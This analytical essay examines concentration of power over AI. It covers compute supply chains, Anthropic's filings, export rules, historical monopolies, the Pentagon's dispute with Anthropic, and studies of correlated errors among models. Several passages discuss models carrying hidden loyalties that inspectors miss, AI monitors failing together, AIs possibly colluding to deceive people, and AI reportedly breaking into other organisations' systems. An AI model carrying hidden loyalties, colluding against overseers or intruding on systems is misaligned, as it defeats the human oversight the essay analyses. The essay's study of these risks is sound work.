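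In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired large financial stakes in the developers and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to restrict what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other firms lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

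Anthropic later gave investors a similar warning in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must file with regulators before it sells shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once. Anthropic warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, or learn things from its purchases that would help them compete.

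These ties don't amount to control. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, so even an investor with billions at stake can't simply give it orders. Anthropic has also spent years on software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to leave any one supplier.

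A supplier that cut off a large customer would also hurt itself. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of a revised prospectus, notes that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish in January and March 2027.

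Dependence on rivals can even protect the public. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's leaders tried to seize power with AI running in another company's data centres, the owners of those data centres could switch it off, presumably without waiting out the 90 days. But they would first have to notice, which is hard because they can see how much computing a customer does but not necessarily what it is for. Investors might also be reluctant to believe that a company they partly own was trying to seize power.

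This protection doesn't cover Google, Meta, Amazon or SpaceX, which run their AI mainly on their own chips. It will weaken for Anthropic too if the company succeeds with Anthropic Direct, its plan to lease dedicated data centres and depend less on its competitors. Anthropic would then be a more independent check on Google, but Google would have less power to restrain Anthropic.

### One chip manufacturer, one maker of machines

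Data centre owners have few chip suppliers to choose from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks the major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia is the largest and sells to nearly everyone. Parekh observes that in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute deals, Nvidia is both a chip supplier and an investor in its customers.

Competition among chip designers is growing. Google's own chips provide almost four million of its roughly five million H100-equivalents of computing power. Broadcom, which helps Google produce these chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

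Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design advanced AI chips, but all four rely on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC and ASML.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, limited AI chip production more than the supply of processors did. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of that memory.

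TSMC and ASML matter because a government that can tell either company whom to supply has influence over every developer that needs new chips, however many developers there are. Neither company develops frontier models or could easily take control of anything with AI, but a government could use that influence to stop a company that was building a secret army of robots, or to cut off new chips to every developer except the one it favoured. An embargo would take effect slowly because chips already installed would keep working for years, so it could do little about a seizure of power that took weeks.

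### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The US government already uses chips in this way against China. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone was using more than that. Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

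Chinese developers could once get around US export rules by renting Nvidia chips in another country's data centre instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Data centre operators in any country now have to consider who their tenants are before buying American chips.

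Moonshot AI, the only Chinese company within about three months of the leader, may be the developer with the most to lose. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Its latest model was about two months behind the leader when Moonshot released the weights. If each new model were also two months behind at release, Moonshot would be five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with one release a year. On the yearly schedule, it would be 14 months behind just before each new model. A developer with less compute might also be further behind on release day.

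The effect may be smaller for several reasons. The US government may grant licences, which the rule allows. By April, Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power as measured by the chips' rated speed, though this may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. Developers with few chips also have a strong reason to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did with V3.

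The rule's effect on the likelihood of concentrated control depends on the scenario. Slowing Chinese developers makes it harder for an autocracy to overtake the democracies, one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate. But the rule does little to prevent a coup within the United States and may remove a safeguard against one. Moonshot is the only one of the seven leading developers outside American jurisdiction, so an American president could not simply order it to stop publishing its weights. If Moonshot fell behind, people would depend more on American companies for open-weight models, and those companies might receive such an order.

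The licence requirement also gives one government a say over who may rent chips in other countries. That is a form of concentrated power over compute, whether or not the requirement's first use was justified.

### Who can afford to stay in

Revenue is at least as concentrated as compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Moonshot has therefore stayed close to the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' revenue, which suggests that having more money gives a company less of a lead than one might expect, at least while followers can learn from the leaders.

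Anthropic's filings show what staying at the frontier costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reported that the company's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so revenue needs to grow by roughly a third to cover these commitments, not counting salaries.

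Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it needs the computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts these unconditional payments at about $276 billion or more, with at least $121.3 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and almost $45 billion to Microsoft. By contrast, most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can leave. The company acknowledges that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*).

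The danger is smaller than the headline figures suggest. About $213.8 billion of the commitments in the early November filing, roughly a quarter, come from agreements that can still be ended or that depend on a supplier first finding finance, buildings or permits. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand. Rubio-Licht attributes Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but its operating loss was only $567 million. Most of the rest was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which cost more to settle as the company becomes more valuable.

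But computing costs rose faster than revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, partly because it bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity. OpenAI is in a similar position, with commitments that Parekh estimates at $750 billion against revenue of about $70 billion a year.

If demand fell short of both companies' expectations, the survivors would probably be developers with another source of income. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, and Amazon out of retail and cloud computing. The same few companies would also include a struggling developer's biggest creditors, some of its shareholders and its most likely buyers. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff is a precedent. A downturn could therefore quickly reduce the number of independent frontier developers and leave their chips and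 researchers with companies that already own most of the compute.

Cloud companies could fail too. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped financing firms that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that most of the 200 or more small cloud companies would fail or merge. Musk competes with them in selling computing power, but Anthropic also warns that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money and may fail to deliver.

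### Altman's warning and his interest in it

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Sam Altman said he fears that a handful of companies or people will control AI. These figures fit that fear better than the reply that many developers are competing. Altman wants society, rather than a few companies, to steer AI, and he expects AI to help people start small businesses on an enormous scale.

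Altman's own company, OpenAI, is one of the handful. It was probably using more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it told investors in a letter that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios. Altman also has a commercial reason to warn about this danger rather than others, because lighter regulation would suit OpenAI and his argument makes its closest competitor look like a threat to freedom. Wheatley thinks Altman was almost certainly referring to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems. Altman opposes moving in that direction because he thinks it trades liberty for safety.

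Anthropic has its own interests, and in July it declined to endorse open-weight models, which compete with its products. Amodei's proposal would restrict companies but give governments more power over AI, and heads of government play a part in more than half of the risk that nonplus estimated.

Small businesses would gain income and useful tools from AI without necessarily gaining control over it. A million firms that rent OpenAI's models can change supplier if prices rise, but OpenAI decides what those models will do, who may use them and which ones it keeps for itself.

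## Historical cases and government policy: when states centralise a technology

OpenAI can decide what its models do only as long as the American government lets it. Governments have taken over new technologies before and broken up companies that monopolised them. Britain's government let a trading company conquer much of India, then took over the territory.

The atomic bomb, the East India Company and Standard Oil are famous because they were extraordinary cases. They can help explain how control concentrates and what weakens it, but we can't use them to estimate how often states step in. The American military also funded much of early computing and the internet, but neither came under a single owner.

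### Four years with the only atomic bomb

In 1942 the US Army took over atomic bomb research from several universities and soon put it under one general, Leslie Groves. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost roughly $2 billion. Companies such as DuPont ran the plants, but the government owned them and everything they produced. Even Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

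Congress kept nuclear weapons work centralised after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the materials that fuel a bomb and made information about the weapons secret by default. It also stopped the sharing of that information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

The United States gained less power than one might expect from being the only country with atomic weapons. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, all stored in pieces. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The American monopoly did not deter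 Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Some people wanted the United States to use its lead before it ran out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Truman's government proposed international control without the threat in the Baruch Plan of June 1946. An international authority would run all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was in place. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed.

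On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb copied from an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Soviet spies. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

Slow production of atomic bombs held the United States back more than any lack of knowledge. An AI developer with a much better model would have less of this problem, because it could run as many copies as its chips allowed on the day it finished training. AI could also do work that bombs can't, such as collecting taxes, watching dissidents and designing better weapons. A country that won a war with atomic weapons would still have needed people to govern what it had won.

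No AI developer has a lead of close to four years. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double more than 13 times in four years, increasing by a factor of about 10,000. But if AI made research ten times as fast, developers could make four years of progress in about five months.

Theft would do more to help a rival catch up in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

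AI chips are easier to restrict than uranium. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up uranium around the world, but it turned out to be fairly common. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each product covered by nuclear export rules, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

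### A company with an army

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For most of its first 150 years it had only enough soldiers to guard its trading posts. Then it went to war with its French counterpart in southern India, and both companies trained large numbers of Indian soldiers in European methods. Competition with a rival company was thus one reason it acquired a serious army.

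The East India Company used its army to defeat Indian rulers. In 1765, after losing to the company in battle, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000 soldiers. AI companies have a similar loop, in which revenue pays for chips that bring in more revenue, but unlike Bengal's farmers, their customers can stop paying.

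When the East India Company ran short of money and asked for a government loan in 1772, Parliament took the chance to attach conditions. In 1784 it put the company under a board of ministers. The company still went on ruling until 1857, when many of its own Indian soldiers rebelled. The Crown took over the following year, 93 years after the company was granted Bengal's taxes.

For people in Britain, the state was an effective but very slow check on the East India Company, which had outgrown its purpose. For Indians, one ruler they couldn't remove replaced another. The company also depended on soldiers who could mutiny, a risk that an executive with an army of loyal robots would not face.

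### Breaking up a monopoly

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by around 1880. The federal government sued it in 1906 under an 1890 antitrust law, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. By then, new competitors had reduced its share of refining to about two-thirds.

The government ended Standard Oil's monopoly by splitting it into 34 companies, without taking over the business, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do the same with AI. But the owners stayed the same, because each shareholder received a stake in all the successor companies. Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of the industry's biggest firms, and he grew richer as their shares rose.

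The case took five years from lawsuit to final ruling, and AT&T's break-up took ten, from 1974 to 1984. Courts working at that pace could still protect customers from an AI monopoly, but they could not stop a company that used a lead of a few months to seize power.

Governments can act much faster when they seize a business. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners got them back because the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to seize them, and he obeyed the ruling.

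### One national AI project or several

Roosevelt's government built the atomic project largely from nothing and with public money. A government that wanted a single AI project today would have to merge privately funded companies. According to Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, while the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

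Even so, the idea has official supporters. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. In December 2024, Forethought published a research note examining the case for merging the Western projects.

A merger should reduce the pressure on companies to hurry and neglect safety, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams within one project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference.

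A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. It would pool the companies' chips, and on Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, the five American developers with the most compute had 3.5 times as much in total as OpenAI alone. A bigger lead would let the merged project slow down at the most dangerous moment, when AI was about to surpass people.

But Forethought sees several reasons why the lead might not grow, or why nobody would use it to slow down. China might merge its developers in response, or try to hold the US back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A huge government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. Politicians who had justified the project as the way to beat China would find it hard to pause, however far ahead the US was.

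Another argument for merging AI projects is that a single project would be easier to protect against theft. It would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government expertise to defend them with. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

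However, a single national project would be an extremely valuable target, so spies would try harder and sooner to get in. Forethought can't say which effect would be larger. It suspects that a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. The government could also provide good security to separate companies, or require them to have it.

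Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best AI to keep up with each other, whereas a single project could keep its best AI for itself. The project's designers could build in some protection by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from political lobbying. But a government could later drop these rules, whereas a company that stopped selling its best AI would lose customers to rivals whatever the government decided.

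Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear and says readers shouldn't be very confident in a merger. It reasoned partly that governments could fairly easily regulate the harmful effects of competition between Western companies, but nearly two years later the American government was still relying on voluntary promises.

Keeping several AI projects has advantages even for someone who trusts the government completely. If the only project makes a serious mistake in training its AI, there is no comparable AI to check it against. Two AIs of unrelated design could criticise each other's arguments, and people would have less reason to suspect that they had agreed to deceive them. Even if both became too powerful for people to defeat, people might decide the outcome of a conflict between them by taking a side. But each extra project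 adds another chance of producing a dangerous AI, and AIs trained in similar ways would be less useful as checks on each other.

### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposes that companies, the United States and its allies form a partnership to train the most advanced models in a few heavily guarded facilities, an arrangement between a national project and a free market. The partnership would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join to gain access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks the partnership could be more legitimate, less threatening to other countries and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by technology companies.

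The plan assumes that training will keep getting more expensive. Belfield thinks a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, requiring tens of millions of H100-equivalents and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few companies could afford this, so only a handful of projects would remain in any case, and the choice would be who runs them. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if cheaper methods let smaller groups catch up.

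Including allies would mean that other governments could object if the American president misused the AI. How much their objections counted would depend on what they could withhold. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Three years later Congress cut Britain off from the research, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. An ally would have more influence if it held part of the computing power or a copy of the weights than if it had only a promise.

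### The White House commitment

The American government has so far chosen neither a merger nor binding rules. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Moonshot, two of the seven leading developers, are not among the signatories listed.

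The companies agreed to introduce strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. They would also name a team to prevent their AI from breaking into other organisations' systems, which it had done several times that summer. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text allows that these steps might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

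*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) mainly objects that no public authority receives the audits or can punish anyone. This would matter a great deal if the danger came from a company's own leader. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace the board, so an auditor who discovered that Meta's AI was secretly loyal to him would report it to directors he could remove.

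Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Its rules could let rivals inspect each other's systems, which is needed to guard against hidden loyalties, but they could equally favour the three companies writing them.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The government was much less tolerant of a company that tried to limit what the government itself could do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance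 of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude but said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

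Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight other companies to run AI on its classified networks, where Anthropic's model had at first been the only one available. Four of them, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, are among the seven leading developers. According to a report in the Miami Herald, the companies had agreed to "any lawful use". The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, explained in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

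The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation along with the wider bans. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

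Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

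### Do rival suppliers weaken a refusal?

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is good evidence that he could threaten Anthropic because he expected to replace it. Nine weeks after the deadline, he had eight companies to choose from. Arms makers face the same problem, since a company that objects to its customer's plans loses the contract to one that doesn't.

The more suppliers a government has, the easier it may be to find one that will agree to an improper demand. Suppose each supplier has an 80 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. A government with one supplier would be refused 80 percent of the time. With five suppliers, it needs only one to agree, and all five would refuse only 33 percent of the time. Real companies watch each other, so one refusal might encourage others to refuse, but it might also make the vacant contract more attractive to them.

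Anthropic's restrictions on the military's use of Claude existed only in a contract, and the company had little power to enforce them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping that use.

Other parts of the story suggest that a company with a better product still has some bargaining power. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. By August the government was discussing further work with Mythos. A company is easier to replace when its rivals' models are equally good, so the small gaps between developers, which people take as a sign that monopoly is unlikely, also make it easier to ignore any one developer's refusal.

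A sole supplier might not have done better, because the government would have depended on it more but would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. Having other customers may protect a company more than having no competitors. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet its revenue kept growing.

The refusal also had effects that a replacement supplier couldn't undo. It made the Pentagon's demands public and led to a ruling that the government may not punish a company for its opinions, though a higher court may still disagree. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers went on to sign with the Pentagon. If enough of those employees had refused to do the work, the Pentagon might have had fewer suppliers to choose from.

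The government also has a good argument, since voters elect a president but not the head of an AI company. A company with a veto over the army would hold a good deal of power, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But if the person giving the orders is abusing power, as in a coup by a head of government, several obedient suppliers would be worse than one that refuses.

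### China's developers and everybody else's

Chinese companies have less room to refuse, and no Chinese AI developer could expect to fight the army in court for nine months and keep most of its business. Segal thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command. It sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards its goals, including the transfer of AI to the armed forces, though he adds that the companies' interests don't always match the state's. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

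China's many developers therefore keep prices down and give people elsewhere good open-weight models, but they do little to restrain their own government.

Other governments worry about depending on either superpower. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to lead in some part of AI, such as chips, energy or talent. They start far behind the United States and China. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had about 10 percent. Segal suspects that self-sufficiency may be a "pipe dream" for these middle powers, particularly if AI begins to improve itself.

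Chatham House is more hopeful. It expects high defence spending and the fear of relying on foreign suppliers to help smaller countries build their own AI industries, much as military contracts once helped Silicon Valley. It thinks these countries have a better chance in the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it than in the race to build the best models. A fall in AI investment might even help them by shifting attention from very expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones.

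These two views are compatible. A country that runs good open-weight models on its own chips can keep its hospitals and ministries working if an American president or a Chinese regulator cuts off access. That independence is valuable, but it wouldn't stop someone with much better AI from seizing power elsewhere. The middle powers' best means of restraining the leaders may be what the leaders still buy from them, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and Korean memory.

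### Races between states

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export rules. They blame American officials and companies for most of the talk of a race, and worry that the talk could start one, which the United States might lose. Either side might also start a war for fear of falling behind, or cut so many corners that both lose control of their AI.

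They recommend that governments share methods for making AI safe, even with their rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such locks make a rogue officer less dangerous, but they also give the leadership more reliable control over the weapons. Methods for making AI obedient would have the same two effects.

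A race between two governments would keep either from dominating the other, as long as both kept up. But it would also concentrate control within each country, because each government would have a reason to merge its developers, hide their work and treat a company that refused an order as a threat to the nation. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence, which supporters of racing see as a defence against foreign tyranny, could also empower dictators at home.

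A race between states can preserve several competing powers and still leave one person in charge of each. The atomic race is an example. Stalin answered the American project in August 1945 by putting his own under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The Soviet test four years later ended the American monopoly, but it did not give ordinary people in either country more say over the bomb. American presidents kept the sole authority to order its use, and Soviet leaders never had to face a free election.

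## Experiments: whether rival AI systems act independently of one another

A developer's rivals can stop it only if they notice what it is doing, and AI will do much of this monitoring. Forethought's advice that armies buy AI from several developers therefore protects an army only if the systems fail in different ways and don't coordinate.

Suppose three AI systems inspect the same software, and each misses 10 percent of the faults. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent of the faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same faults, 10 percent still get through, and the second and third systems find nothing that the first missed.

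Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose every AI trained by current methods misses the same 50 of every 1,000 faults, and each checker misses another 50 at random. Each checker still misses 10 percent of the faults, but all three together miss 5 percent. Adding ten more checkers would not change that figure. The calculation also assumes that faults arise by accident, whereas somebody hiding a secret loyalty in a model would try to make it one of the 50 faults that every checker misses.

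### Shared mistakes

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs from 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

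Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar ability from other developers. Frontier models are all accurate, so they are likely to be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

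Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms made unrelated choices, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. With real models, about 20 percent got none, because the models ranked applicants in largely the same way.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how we expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions we include. For example, if some questions are hard for all models, even unrelated models will often get the same ones wrong.

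Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to allow for difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

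When all nine AI judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality. Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The explanation hardly matters for a safeguard, since a fault that every AI misses because it is too hard still goes undetected.

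The largest test of 2026 models is somewhat more encouraging. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. The best model missed 16 percent of the problems, and all 67 missed the same 5 percent. So for about two-thirds of the problems the best model missed, at least one other model had the right answer. But if the models had failed independently, there would have been almost no problems that all 67 missed. The 5 percent is only 17 problems, and any problem whose official answer is wrong would also count as missed by every model.

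Choosing models from different providers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Among 15 models that Chen studied more closely, the average correlation on a mix of tests was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 for the same provider and 0.38 for different providers.

The form of the question mattered more. When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen asked them again without the options, there were ten that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. The second result is more relevant to inspecting an AI for a hidden loyalty, because the inspector has no list of options to guess from.

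How people combine the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A safeguard that acts on any single warning could therefore catch far more than one that needs a majority, but it would also raise more false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly flag 10 percent of sound systems, about 27 percent of sound systems will get at least one false warning.

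Shared mistakes could also affect governments that use AI to predict a rival's next move. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. An official who consulted all three might treat their agreement as independent confirmation, but would have learned only slightly more than from consulting one.

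AI developers share more than chips and data centres, which helps explain these results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that they train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test on the same benchmarks. It cites research in which combining different models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined. A buyer who wants independent checkers should therefore measure how often the models fail together, and repeat the measurement after every update, instead of assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

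### Similar answers when no answer is wrong

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". On 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models averaged 71 to 82 percent on a scale of similarity in meaning. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

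*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the metaphors do not fall into two clusters. They also object that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

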